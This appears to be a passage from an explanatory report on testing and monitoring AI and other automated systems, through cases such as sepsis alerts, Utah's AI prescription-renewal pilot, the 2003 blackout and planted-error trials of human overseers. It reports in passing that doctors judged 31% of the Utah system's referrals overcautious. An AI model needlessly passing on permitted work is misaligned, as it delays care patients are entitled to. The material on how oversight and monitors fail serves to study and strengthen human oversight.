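The table counts each visit once, however many scores the patient received. Nurses see alerts one at a time, and many alerts concern the same patient. Using individual scores, Wong and colleagues estimated that staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that develops within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce interruptions but would not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

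The second version is better overall. Among the cases it caught, the typical alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinicians' first relevant order, depending on the site. The study did not measure whether fewer patients died. It also could not rule out the feedback problem, because staff saw version 2's alerts. However, sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the switch.

### Bridges that have not failed

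A large hospital treats enough sepsis patients to count the cases that an AI system misses, but bridges rarely fail. The training data for a system that predicts bridge failure therefore consist almost entirely of readings from a sound bridge, and engineers can measure the system's false alarms but hardly ever its sensitivity.

Testing a system on a few damage cases reveals little about how reliably it detects damage. A system that detects only 37% of such damage would still detect three out of three cases about one time in 20, so a perfect result on three cases does not rule out a sensitivity that low. By the same standard, ten out of ten rules out only sensitivities below about 74%. Even this assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the damage that will eventually occur. Engineers can simulate damage on a computer to get more cases, but then the result depends on how well the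 simulation represents the bridge.

The Z24 bridge in Switzerland is a rare exception, because it was due for demolition and engineers were free to damage it. It was a concrete road bridge over a motorway, built in the 1960s. Researchers recorded its vibrations and temperatures for most of a year, starting in November 1997. In late summer 1998 they damaged it in stages, for example by lowering one of its piers and cutting some of the steel tendons that held the concrete in compression.

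Every bridge has natural frequencies, the rates at which it tends to vibrate when traffic or wind disturbs it. Damage usually makes a bridge less stiff and lowers these frequencies, so many monitoring systems look for a drop. But Peeters and De Roeck (2001), in *One-year monitoring of the Z24-Bridge*, found that Z24's first four frequencies varied by 14 to 18% before anyone had damaged the bridge. Temperature was the main cause. In freezing weather the asphalt stiffened and raised the frequencies, and in warmer weather they fell.

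A monitoring system that ignores temperature may falsely report damage when a cold spell ends, or miss real damage in a frost because the stiff asphalt offsets the concrete's loss of stiffness. Peeters and De Roeck used data from the months before the damage to model how frequency depended on temperature. They could then detect the damage by looking for frequencies outside the range the model predicted.

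An owner who tests such a system only from May to September will not learn how frost affects it. The trial should cover at least a full year, and preferably include an unusually cold winter. Success on the Z24 bridge is also weak evidence that a system will work on a steel suspension bridge, which has different materials and fails in different ways.

### Sleipner A and the hand calculation

Designers of structures also have few failures to learn from, but they can often calculate the right answer independently. The sinking of the Sleipner A platform shows how useful this can be, although it involved ordinary analysis software rather than AI.

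Sleipner A was planned as a North Sea gas platform standing on a cluster of hollow concrete cells. On 23 August 1991, a cell wall failed while engineers were lowering the base into a fjord near Stavanger as a trial. Water came in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the base sank. Everyone on board escaped, but the loss was about 700 million dollars.

The designers had used the finite element method, in which software divides a structure into many small pieces and calculates the forces on each. Where three cells met, the pieces were too large and badly shaped, so the analysis underestimated the shear forces by about 47%. Shear forces tend to make one part of a wall slide past the next. The designers made the walls too thin for the true forces, and the steel reinforcement at the joint was also badly anchored.

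A rough check of the shear takes a few lines of arithmetic. At a depth of 65 metres, water presses on each square metre with a force of about 650 kilonewtons. A horizontal strip of wall one metre high and roughly four metres wide, with no water pressure behind it, therefore bears a total force of about 650 × 4 = 2,600 kilonewtons. The supports at its two ends must carry all of this force, about 1,300 kilonewtons each. If the software reports 690, someone has to explain the difference of 610 kilonewtons.

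This check works because it does not use the software's division of the structure into pieces. A second engineer who reran the same input file would have got the same wrong answer. *The Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 1997) describes how the designers of the replacement base went back to hand methods from before such software existed, because they could not wait for new computer results. The replacement went into service in 1993.

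An engineer without access to the code of an AI tool that sizes beams could still check its answer against a hand calculation based on the loads and supports. Hand calculations cannot easily cover complicated vibrations or thousands of members. They are best at catching gross errors in the few places where a failure would bring down the rest of the structure.

### Utah's AI prescription renewals

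Utah has given staged release an unusually public trial by allowing the company Doctronic to use AI to renew prescriptions. The system is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances, which are drugs with a risk of abuse. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the system could originally renew 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

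The release has three phases. In the first, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, the system sends renewals to pharmacies itself and doctors review them soon afterwards. Healthesystems reports that the original plan applied this phase to the next 1,000 patients. In the third, according to KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*, doctors review only a random sample.

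Doctronic had some evidence before the pilot began. Its proposal, attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Doctronic's chief executive co-wrote the study. More importantly, the study tested a different task from the pilot. A system that can choose a treatment for a sore throat may not be able to tell when a patient's blood pressure drug has become unsafe.

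The pilot has since produced evidence on renewals themselves, with results for the first five months reported in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

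Out of 1,000 requests, the system would recommend about 720 renewals, and doctors would delay about 65 of them. In the second phase, those 65 patients could collect their drugs before a doctor asked for the missing information. Many of them would probably come to no harm. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy recorded no serious safety incidents in its status note, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, and said that disagreements reported so far carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

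A doctor's agreement with the AI is also weaker evidence than a match with a known right answer. The doctors judged the renewals from information the AI had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a new drug, they might not think of it. A stricter test would have a second doctor interview some of the patients and decide without seeing the AI's recommendation.

The number of cases reviewed also matters. At first, the pilot could advance after 250 prescriptions in total, little more than one for each drug on the list. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each medication group now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) had reported a similar rule in January, so the company may have planned to apply it before the contract required it. The office also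 removed butalbital and flecainide from the list.

The new rule is much better because renewals of safer drugs can no longer mask an error peculiar to one group. It still cannot rule out rare errors. If one renewal in 1,000 would cause serious harm, doctors who review 250 have only about a 22% chance of seeing even one such case.

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and urged the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) answered that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. That was a good answer, but only for the first phase. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that doctors still reviewed every order but that the company expected to move to full automation soon.

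A group can advance only with the state's approval, and the office says a missed benchmark stops the advance. Doctronic's agreement was due to end in October 2026 unless the office extended it. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported on 4 November that Utah had kept the programme, but did not mention a formal extension or a move to the second phase.

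Utah has used staged release for riskier permissions. Since 5 October, Nolla Health has let AI choose and prescribe acne creams and gels. A doctor reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they are issued, the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly afterwards, and then at least 10% of prescriptions each month. At that minimum rate, nine out of ten wrong prescriptions in the last stage would go unreviewed. This may be acceptable for a cream that causes redness, but much less so for a drug that affects heart rhythm.

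### Testing the overseer and the system together

The Utah figures measure how often doctors disagree with the AI, but not how many unsafe renewals the doctors let through. To find that out, a tester has to mix outputs that are known to be wrong into a larger set of correct ones, give them all to the overseers and record what they do.

Suppose a nurse reviews 200 outputs from an AI system, 20 of which contain planted errors. She corrects 12 of the 20 errors and wrongly changes nine of the 180 correct outputs. Her correction rate is 60% and her wrongful override rate is 5%. If 1% of the system's outputs are wrong in ordinary use, then at the same rates she would correct 60 errors and wrongly change 495 correct outputs in every 10,000. Her oversight is worthwhile only if correcting one error matters more than wrongly changing about eight correct outputs.

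Because the test used only 20 planted errors, the result is compatible with a true correction rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The test may also overstate how many errors she would correct in normal work, because one output in ten was wrong and people tend to search less carefully when errors are rarer. Testers can make the test more realistic by spreading the planted errors over weeks of normal work, but they then need a reliable way to stop any error the overseer accepts from reaching a patient. A simulator is safer for testing oversight of a power grid.

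Airports have done something similar for years, using ordinary software to insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. The screener finds out immediately afterwards that the image was fake, and her supervisor gets a record of how many of these images she caught.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, ran such a test on 27 radiologists. Each read 50 breast X-rays alongside suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly. A test without planted errors would therefore have found almost no difference between the two groups.

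Experiments like these also show what a legal compliance checklist leaves out. The questions on the left are based on examples that Langer and colleagues derive from the EU's oversight rules, and the trials on the right are possible counterparts.

| Checklist question | Trial |
|---|---|
| Has the overseer had training on the system's limits? | Give her cases beyond those limits and count how many she refuses to leave to the system |
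| Does she know about automation bias? | Compare her accuracy with right and wrong advice |
| Is there a stop button? | Simulate a fault and time how long she takes to reach a safe state |

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the checklist with an experiment, which would be run only when the checklist gives no clear result. This would save money, but in high-stakes settings it would be safer to require at least a small experiment even when the checklist is fully met. They also note that it is unclear how often to repeat the experiment, for instance after a software update or when new overseers arrive. Without a standard fixed in advance, an organisation can later defend almost any arrangement as the best possible.

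The research seminar that Langer and colleagues reported adds a comparative approach, in which researchers try several designs of an overseer's screen or procedure. This helps deployers because they usually have to choose between two workable arrangements, which doesn't require a universal measure of good oversight.

### Who can run the tests

The provider has the code and the training data, but it also has a financial interest in selling the product. The deployer can measure accuracy without the code or training data because it has the outputs and knows what happened to the patients. Michigan, for example, could test Epic's model this way because the hospital's own records contained both the scores and the outcomes.

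Smaller hospitals may have the same data but nobody to analyse them. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), Nong and colleagues used 2023 survey data and found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on local data, and 44% had checked the models for bias. Hospitals without analysts could share a testing team, as long as the team still looks at each hospital's results separately.

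Outsiders depend much more on what the provider tells them. Wong and colleagues, for example, cited a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees as their source for Epic's own figures for version 2.

In the United States, a 2024 rule known as HTI-1 requires companies that supply predictive software as part of a federally certified health record to disclose information about it under 31 headings. These include its intended use, the uses to avoid, the training data, measures of accuracy and fairness, and plans for updates. The requirement took effect at the start of 2025. Certification is voluntary, but federal payment programmes give hospitals strong reasons to use certified records.

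The rule does not require anyone to run an outside test. If the company has no results from one, the record system may list them as unavailable. The system also only has to show the descriptions to a limited set of identified users, so the nurse who receives an alert may not be able to read them. In December 2025 the ASTP, which wrote the rule, proposed removing these "model card" requirements. Companies must follow them until a final rule repeals them.

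A second law, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, exempts some decision software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This gives companies a reason to explain recommendations, but an explanation does not include the software's error rate.

A hospital needs the right to run its own test cases, keep every score, publish the results and hear about updates before they go live, and it can ask for these rights in its contract. Mello, the Stanford scholar whom TechTarget quotes on the Utah pilot, warns that vendors may make significant changes after a system has been accepted without facing the same scrutiny again. With notice of each update, the hospital could at least run its old cases through the new version before its patients receive the scores.

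## Noticing that a system has failed

A hospital can test a system on old cases only occasionally, and the system may fail between tests. Failure recognition means noticing that the system as a whole has become unreliable. A nurse who finds that one child's sepsis score is too low has spotted a wrong output, but she recognises a failure when she realises that scores have been too low all week, perhaps because laboratory results no longer reach the model.

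A reviewer who corrects only the scores that look odd will miss the wrong ones that look plausible. But she can't treat every error as a sign that the system has failed. A model that is right 90% of the time still gets one case in ten wrong, so she has to detect a change in how often it is wrong.

A failure is easy to notice when the system visibly stops, for instance when its screen goes blank. A silent stop is harder to detect, because a crashed alarm program produces no alarms, just like a working one on a quiet day. A system may also keep running but perform worse, while its outputs still arrive on time and look the same as before.

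### Forty heart sounds

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors notice when an AI system gets worse. Their 48 participants, whom they call physicians, were 18 final-year medical students, 19 doctors practising under supervision and 11 more experienced doctors.

Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI recommendation for each. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had edited the recommendations by hand so that nine of the first ten were correct, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as a further clue that something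 was wrong.

The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to see the recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half gave their own answer first, then saw the recommendation and could change it. Schlicker and colleagues expected this second procedure, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, to help people catch bad recommendations because they would already have thought about the case.

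| | First block | Last block |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommendations that were correct | 90% | 0% |
| Participants' final answers that were correct | 81% | 58% |
| Confidence in their own answers, out of 5 | 3.39 | 3.04 |
| Trust in the AI system, out of 5 | 3.40 | 3.03 |

Only six of the 48 participants reported declining reliability before the researchers asked explicitly about changes in the system. After that question, the number rose to 18. Yet anyone who understood what was happening in the last block could have answered every case in it correctly by choosing the opposite of each recommendation.

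Cognitive forcing did not help. In the last block, participants who committed to an answer before seeing the recommendation were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. This is weak evidence that the procedure does harm, because each group had only 24 people and individual results varied widely. But it doesn't support the idea that forming a view first is enough protection.

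In the cognitive-forcing group, the accuracy of participants' first answers did not decline significantly over the experiment, but their confidence in those answers fell, and it did so sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led doctors to question their own judgement instead of the system's.

The decline was also hard to notice within a block of ten cases. If a doctor working alone is right 80% of the time, and her errors are unrelated to the AI's, she will disagree with a 90% accurate system in about 26 cases out of 100 and with a 60% accurate one in about 44. In ten cases, that is a rise from two or three disagreements to four or five. Participants received no feedback on the right answers, so a doctor could not tell which disagreements came from the AI's errors.

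Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight: doctors and AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than doctors alone. In the first block, the participants were less accurate than the AI. In the other three, they stopped some of the AI's errors and were more accurate than it, but they were still less accurate than the unassisted first answers.

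The authors list several limits. More than a third of the participants were still students, although experience made no difference to the results. Participants did the task in a laboratory, without a patient to examine or any other clinical information. Reliability fell quickly and always in the same order, whereas a real system might fluctuate or worsen more subtly. The last block combined wrong recommendations with mismatched displays, so their effects cannot be separated. The authors expect tiredness and time pressure to make the task harder in practice. But a clinic would eventually supply evidence that the participants lacked, such as an ultrasound scan of the heart.

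### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario. It began in northern Ohio, where operators at the utility FirstEnergy had not noticed that their control room's alarm program had stopped working. They depended on the program, which was ordinary software rather than AI, because nobody can watch every line and power station at once.

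The following timeline comes from *August 14th Blackout*, the official investigation by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force. AEP is a neighbouring utility that shared some lines with FirstEnergy.

| Time | What happened | What people at FirstEnergy did |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrived, and the program stalled soon afterwards | Operators carried on as normal |
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line cut out and reconnected | AEP rang at 14:32, but operators had no alarm and did not pursue it |
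| 14:41 to 14:54 | The server running the alarm program failed, then its backup | Automatic pages reached the IT staff, who did not tell the operators |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line hit a tree and failed | Operators did not know |
| 15:08 | IT staff restarted the main server, but the alarm program stayed frozen | They believed they had fixed it and did not check with the operators |
| 15:19 | AEP rang again with confirmation from the site | An operator replied that without alarms they saw no problem |
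| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line hit a tree and failed | Operators did not know |
| 15:35 | Callers reported voltage spikes and other disturbances | Operators suspected a fault on somebody else's system |
| 15:42 | The Star–South Canton line had just failed for good | An operator told the IT staff that nothing was updating |
| 16:06 | The Sammis–Star line failed, and the blackout began to spread | |

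For 88 minutes, the operators took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was sound. Outside callers kept giving them contrary evidence, but the operators checked it against the tools in their own control room. AEP also had difficulty with evidence that did not fit. One minute after its call at 15:19, it dismissed correct readings from its own substation as a "fluke".

Outside evidence can also be wrong in its details. At 15:45 a tree-trimming crew reported a fault it had seen but named the wrong line. The operator could see power flowing on that line, so the report only added to the confusion, even though the fault was real.

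Many clues were available inside the company too. On some of the control room's paper charts, the pens had drawn a flat line at the last valid reading. The IT staff knew about the server failures. One operator's log has an entry about the loss of alarms at 14:14, though it may have been written later. But the operators rarely shared what they knew. They kept separate handwritten logs, and one of them worked across the hall.

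The regional coordinator, MISO, might have caught the problem. It had software that estimated the state of the grid and tested whether the grid could survive the next failure. But shortly after noon, an analyst switched off the automatic runs while correcting an error, then forgot to switch them on again and went to lunch. A second data problem followed, and the tools were effectively out of service until 16:04.

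NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the final report of the industry's reliability organisation, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and attributes the blackout to decisions by people and organisations. This correction is useful because even a perfect alarm would have left the trees near the power lines untrimmed. Still, if the operators had recognised the problem earlier, they could have contained it by cutting less demand. The Task Force's modelling indicates that cutting 500 to 1,000 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have kept the Sammis–Star line in service. Just before that line failed, the operators would have needed to cut about 1,500 megawatts.

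### The Hartford roof

The Civic Center in Hartford, Connecticut, had a steel roof measuring about 91 by 110 metres. Its engineers checked the unusual, money-saving design with computer analysis that was advanced for its time, though it used ordinary software rather than AI. *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001) reports that the analysis predicted the middle of the roof would sag by 330 millimetres. After workers lifted the frame into place, the measured sag was twice that.

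According to the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2020), the engineers replied that the calculations included simplifying assumptions and that such a difference was within the expected range. Later, a subcontractor found that brackets for the outer panels would not fit because the frame had bent too far. The project manager told him to deal with it, so he altered the brackets. After the arena opened, a citizen warned that the sag looked dangerous, and the engineers and the contractor assured the city that all was well.

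The roof collapsed under snow at 4:19 a.m. on 18 January 1978, a few hours after about 5,000 people had watched a basketball game beneath it. Nobody was hurt. The load that night was about half of what Martin and Delatte say the roof should have been able to carry.

Real structures normally differ somewhat from calculations, so the engineers' answer was not absurd in principle, but a deflection twice the calculated value needed a specific explanation. The frame weighed about 112 kilograms per square metre, instead of the 88 they had assumed. If the model had otherwise been right, the extra weight would have increased the deflection by only about 28%.

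The city's investigators found that the model left out many of the smaller steel members and applied the roof's weight only at the main joints. It therefore could not show that long bars in the top layer lacked proper bracing and might buckle. A second firm also blamed gross design errors but thought twisting had started the collapse, while a consultant for the architect's insurer blamed a faulty weld. The designers disputed the city's findings, and no court ruled on the cause because the parties settled.

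Whichever explanation is right, the measurements had shown for years that the roof was not behaving as the computer model predicted. A limit agreed before construction might have made this harder to dismiss. For example, if the roof sagged over 20% more than predicted, the contract could have required work to stop until an engineer outside the design team had explained why.

### Comparing the system with something independent

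People can recognise a hidden failure only by comparing the system with a source of information that does not share its fault. In Ohio that source was other companies' instruments, and in Hartford it was the roof itself. A backup can share the fault, as when FirstEnergy's second server took over the alarm program in its stalled state and failed 13 minutes later.

The simplest independent check on an alarm system is a regular signal that it is still working, which engineers call a heartbeat. FirstEnergy's system had no alarm for the failure of its own alarms. If it had sent a test alarm to the operators' desks every five minutes, and a separate device had sounded after two of them failed to arrive, the operators would have known of the failure by about 14:25, before the first line fault in the timeline.

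The test alarm has to travel the same route as a real one. At 15:08 the restarted server's diagnostics confirmed that every expected program was running, but the alarm program produced no alarms. A hospital could test a sepsis model the same way, by every hour feeding it alarming results for an invented patient and checking that the alert reaches a test screen.

Even without a test signal, silence can be a sign that a system has failed if someone knows how often alarms normally come. If a control room receives three an hour on average, at random times, an hour without any happens by chance about one time in 20, and 88 minutes without any happens about one time in 80. A silent month is almost no evidence of failure in a bridge system that gives one warning a year.

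A heartbeat signal shows only that a system is running. To find out whether it is still accurate, the deployer can track outcomes by comparing its outputs with what later happened. Suppose a sepsis model normally catches 60% of cases and a hospital has 40 cases a month, so the model should catch about 24. If its catch rate falls to 45%, it will catch about 18, but a model still catching 60% on average would also catch 18 or fewer in roughly one month out of 25. After three months at the lower rate, the total would be about 54 instead of 72, which is very unlikely to be chance. A hospital with ten cases a month would need a year to gather as much evidence.

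A system may also get worse in one hospital, with one generation of devices or for one group of patients while staying accurate overall, as *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns. If 5% of images come from a new scanner and accuracy on those images falls from 90% to 60%, overall accuracy falls only from 90% to 88.5%. Checking each group separately, as Utah does for each group of medications, avoids this problem, but smaller groups take longer to produce enough cases.

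### Drift and quicker warnings

A system can get worse even if nobody changes its code. This is called drift, and it happens when the conditions in which a model is used no longer match those in which it was trained. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists causes that include new kinds of patient, changes in clinical practice, different devices or coding systems, and changes in how common a disease is. If a laboratory starts reporting a blood test in new units, a model's scores could become wrong overnight.

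Deployers can check for changes in a system's inputs without waiting for outcomes. If the share of patients with no result for a certain blood test jumps from its usual 5% to 40%, an analyst can investigate the same day. The check is quick because it only compares new data with earlier data and needs no diagnoses, but this also means it can't show whether accuracy has fallen. Inputs can change when nothing is wrong, as when the Z24 bridge's frequencies changed with the weather while the bridge was sound. A new treatment could also change what a blood result means while the results themselves look the same.

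A second sensor or method gives more direct evidence of a fault. If two strain gauges on the same beam disagree, there is a fault, and a third gauge can help show which one is wrong. But if all three share a cable, damage to it can cut off or distort all their readings.

A person can be the second method. AI scribes, for example, draft a doctor's notes of a consultation. *Beyond Time Saved* recommends that clinicians write their own brief version of about one note in 20 (one a day for a doctor who sees 20 patients a day) before they read the AI's. By comparing the two, they may find things that the AI regularly leaves out, such as a patient's family circumstances.

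This resembles the cognitive forcing that failed in the heart-sound experiment, where each doctor had to settle each disagreement alone and on the spot. A hospital could instead store the first answers and count disagreements with the AI across many doctors. Under the earlier assumptions, the count would rise from about 26 to 44 in every 100 cases if the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to 60%. An analyst could easily see that change, even if no single doctor noticed it.

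Counting overrides, another common measure, is less reliable for this purpose. Doctors who lose confidence in themselves before they lose trust in the system, as the participants did, may give in to many of its bad recommendations, and those cases will never be counted as overrides.

### Monitoring after launch

Schlicker and colleagues conclude that hospitals and providers may be better placed to detect malfunctions at scale than a doctor under time pressure. It is unclear how many hospitals do this. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and early testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch.

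This finding does not fully support Yesil's headline. A study may leave out a monitoring arrangement that existed, especially if it focused on the model's performance. Twelve studies is also a small sample, and his short article does not name the review or explain how the studies were chosen. The finding is better read as a gap in what researchers report than as proof that oversight ends at launch.

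*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps Into a Deployment-Derived AI Readiness Preimplementation Checklist* retrospectively applied a checklist to two British deployments. Data governance and purchasing were relatively complete when the systems or pilots started, but plans for monitoring and rules for stopping were less complete. The researchers did not formally test whether different assessors would give the same ratings, so the comparison is only rough.

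Hospitals that want to monitor AI better have little research to help them choose a method. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) describes the evidence on specific monitoring methods as sparse and varied. In Australia, the *3rd National Policy Roadmap* (2026) from AAAiH, an alliance for AI in healthcare, calls for immediate priority and resources for monitoring AI in routine use.

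Some of the money for oversight would have to pay for staff to compare what they notice. A nurse may think the scores look strange while an analyst sees that laboratory data are missing, and neither has the whole explanation. A hospital can give them one place to report both observations and one person who must read them. It can also decide before launch how large a fall in accuracy, or how long a gap in the data, will lead it to suspend the system. Once staff are used to relying on the system, they may find it easier to explain away a bad month.

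## Deciding whether to follow or override a single output

A system that works as well as it did in testing still produces some wrong outputs. A nurse who sees a low sepsis score for a child must decide whether to follow it, usually before anyone can know whether it is right. She can make a mistake by following a wrong score or overriding a correct one, and steps that prevent one of these mistakes often cause more of the other.

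*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses this task with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people, such as radar operators, distinguish real signals from background noise.

### Doubt, and how much of it to act on

Suppose the nurse rated how doubtful each score looks to her. Wrong scores would look more doubtful on average, but some right scores would look more doubtful than some wrong ones. For example, a wrong score for a quiet child might seem fine, while a right one for a child flushed from crying might seem odd. Whatever level of doubt she requires before overriding a score, she will accept some wrong scores and override some right ones.

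A nurse's results depend on how well she can tell right scores from wrong ones, which psychologists write as d′ ("d-prime"), and on her criterion, the amount of doubt she needs before she objects. Warning nurses about automation bias may simply make them object more often, which corrects more wrong scores but also overrides more right ones. Giving them laboratory results sooner may raise d′, which lets them correct more wrong scores without overriding more right ones.

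According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), an overseer can tell whether to follow or override an output only if the relevant clues are available in time, she notices them, and she interprets them correctly. A blood result that arrives after the decision can't help her, however skilled she is.

A hospital can calculate d′ from the correction rate and the wrongful override rate. Suppose a nurse overrides a score when her doubt about it exceeds a certain limit, and that her doubts about right and wrong scores follow two bell curves of equal width. If she wrongly overrides 2% of right scores, the limit is 2.05 standard deviations above her average doubt about right scores. If she corrects 60% of wrong scores, it is 0.25 standard deviations below her average doubt about wrong scores. Her d′ is the sum of these distances, or 2.3.

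### When review does more good than harm

Review adds correct outcomes only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. This means *e* × *c* must be larger than (1 − *e*) × *w*, where *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and *w* is the share of correct outputs that they wrongly override.

If 5% of 1,000 outputs are wrong, this nurse corrects 30 of the 50 errors and wrongly overrides 19 of the 950 right outputs, a net gain of 11 right outputs. If only 1% are wrong, she corrects six of the ten errors and wrongly overrides about 20 of the 990 right outputs, a net loss of about 14. She breaks even when about 3.2% of outputs are wrong. An upgrade that makes the system more accurate can therefore make her review harmful, even though her skill hasn't changed.

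She can avoid the loss by changing her criterion. The table shows the net gains per 1,000 outputs for three nurses with the same d′ of 2.3 who need different amounts of doubt before they object. In the last column, correcting one error is worth as much as avoiding ten wrongful overrides.

| When she objects | Errors corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Net gain, 5% wrong | Net gain, 1% wrong | Weighted net gain, 1% wrong |
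|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only when almost certain | 24% | 0.13% | +11 | +1 | +23 |
| At moderate doubt | 60% | 2% | +11 | −14 | +40 |
| At slight doubt | 85% | 10% | −53 | −91 | −14 |

A nurse who objects to an AI's output at slight doubt catches the most errors but also does the most harm by rejecting correct outputs. When errors are rare and rejecting a correct output is as harmful as missing an error, it's best to object only when almost certain. If missing an error is ten times as harmful, moderate doubt is enough.

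If correcting an error is worth *k* times as much as avoiding a wrongful override, the nurse should override an output when the probability that it is wrong exceeds 1/(*k* + 1). This threshold is 50% when the two mistakes are equally bad and about 9% when *k* is ten. Suppose 1% of scores are wrong, and she notices a sign that is 20 times as common with wrong scores as with right ones. The odds that this score is wrong are then 20 to 99, or a probability of about 17%. She should override it if *k* is ten, but not if the two mistakes are equally bad.

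How much doubt should justify overriding an output also depends on whether the output indicates danger. A nurse who wrongly overrides a low sepsis score may cause an unnecessary blood test, but one who wrongly overrides a high score may leave sepsis untreated. She should therefore need less doubt to override a low score than a high one.

These sums assume that her correction rate stays the same as the system improves, but it may fall. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) describes tests of commercial face recognition software, which can wrongly match photographs of two different people. Stricter settings produced fewer false matches, but human reviewers were worse at catching the ones that remained. If the nurse's correction rate fell to 40% when the error rate fell to 1%, her net loss would grow from 14 to about 16 per 1,000. Reviewers' success also varied between programs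 with similar accuracy, so a buyer can't infer from a product's error rate how easily people will catch its errors.

An overseer who correctly rejects an output may still replace it with another wrong answer. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) reports experiments in which language models reviewed a language model's answers. A model that reviewed its own work detected more errors than any other reviewer, yet accuracy did not improve significantly. It rejected 35% of the answers that were already correct and made 6.6 rejections for every useful repair, compared with 2.3 for a reviewer from a different family of models. A hospital that counts only the errors its nurses detect could misjudge them because it would miss correct outputs they rejected and wrong answers they substituted, though the experiments' figures are weak evidence of how nurses perform.

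### Forty-four physicians and three planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and his co-authors tested whether training in AI protects doctors from wrong advice. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o.

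The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, they planted errors in three of the six. Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, their final choice and the next steps they proposed.

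| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Right first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in reasoning scores runs from 8.3 to 19.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The scores are averages over six cases, three of which contained planted errors. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, the loss there was about 28 points.

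On the same assumption, physicians still chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the flawed cases. Some of them may never have seen the wrong advice, so this figure does not measure how often physicians corrected it. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

The trial may show only the ordinary effect of wrong information rather than automation bias, since doctors also tend to do worse after a mistaken suggestion from a colleague or a textbook. A drop in scores alone does not show that the physicians relied on the AI more than its accuracy warranted.

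The trial cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because it had no group that worked without AI and none that received the same advice from a person. To test them, researchers could give one group no advice and two others the same text, attributed to an AI system for one and to a colleague with the same record of accuracy for the other. If the advice did more harm when attributed to AI, that would be evidence of a bias towards machines. Researchers could also vary the stated accuracy. Doctors who followed a source described as right 60% of the time as readily as one described as right 95% of the time would be relying too much on the less accurate source, whether it was an AI system or a person.

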